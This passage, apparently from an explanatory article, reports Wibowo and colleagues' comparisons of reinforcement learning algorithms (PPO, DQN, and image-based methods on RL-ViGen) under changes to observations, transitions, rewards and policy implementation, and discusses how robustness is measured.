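| Observation | The agent's view of nearby squares moves by one square each way | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Policy in practice | The program rounds the numbers it uses to choose actions | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
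| Transition rule | Obstacles move one square at every step | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| Reward | Smaller rewards and penalties, and a higher cost per move | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |

PPO did best after the change in observations and worst after the change in the transition rule, where DQN did best. A researcher who tested only one of these changes would therefore have recommended PPO or DQN depending on which change it was. Wibowo and colleagues also combine success, recovery time and final performance into a single score. That score gives the same winner in four of the five cases, but in the fifth, where the program rounds its numbers, it puts PPO slightly ahead of DQN. Results varied widely between runs, and several of the differences between algorithms are small by comparison.

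Because the agents kept learning, the table measures how well they adapted, not how robust their trained policies were. Wibowo and colleagues also report how much the success rate shifted in the first episode after each change, before any further learning. These figures are weak evidence about robustness, because each success rate is a running average over 50 episodes and a single episode can move it by at most two percentage points.

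For policies that stop learning after training, they draw on RL-ViGen, an existing benchmark for agents that learn from images. In tasks for a robotic hand, two training methods with similar scores in training swapped places depending on the change:

| Hardest version of each change | PIE-G | SGQN |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 60% success | 32% success |
| Camera position and angle | 16% success | 51% success |

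Naming the component can still be too vague. Wibowo and colleagues class both the weather and the road layout in RL-ViGen's driving tasks as initial states, because both are fixed when an episode begins. One method, SVEA, scored about 90 in training and 98 after mild changes in weather, but only 3.3 on new road layouts.
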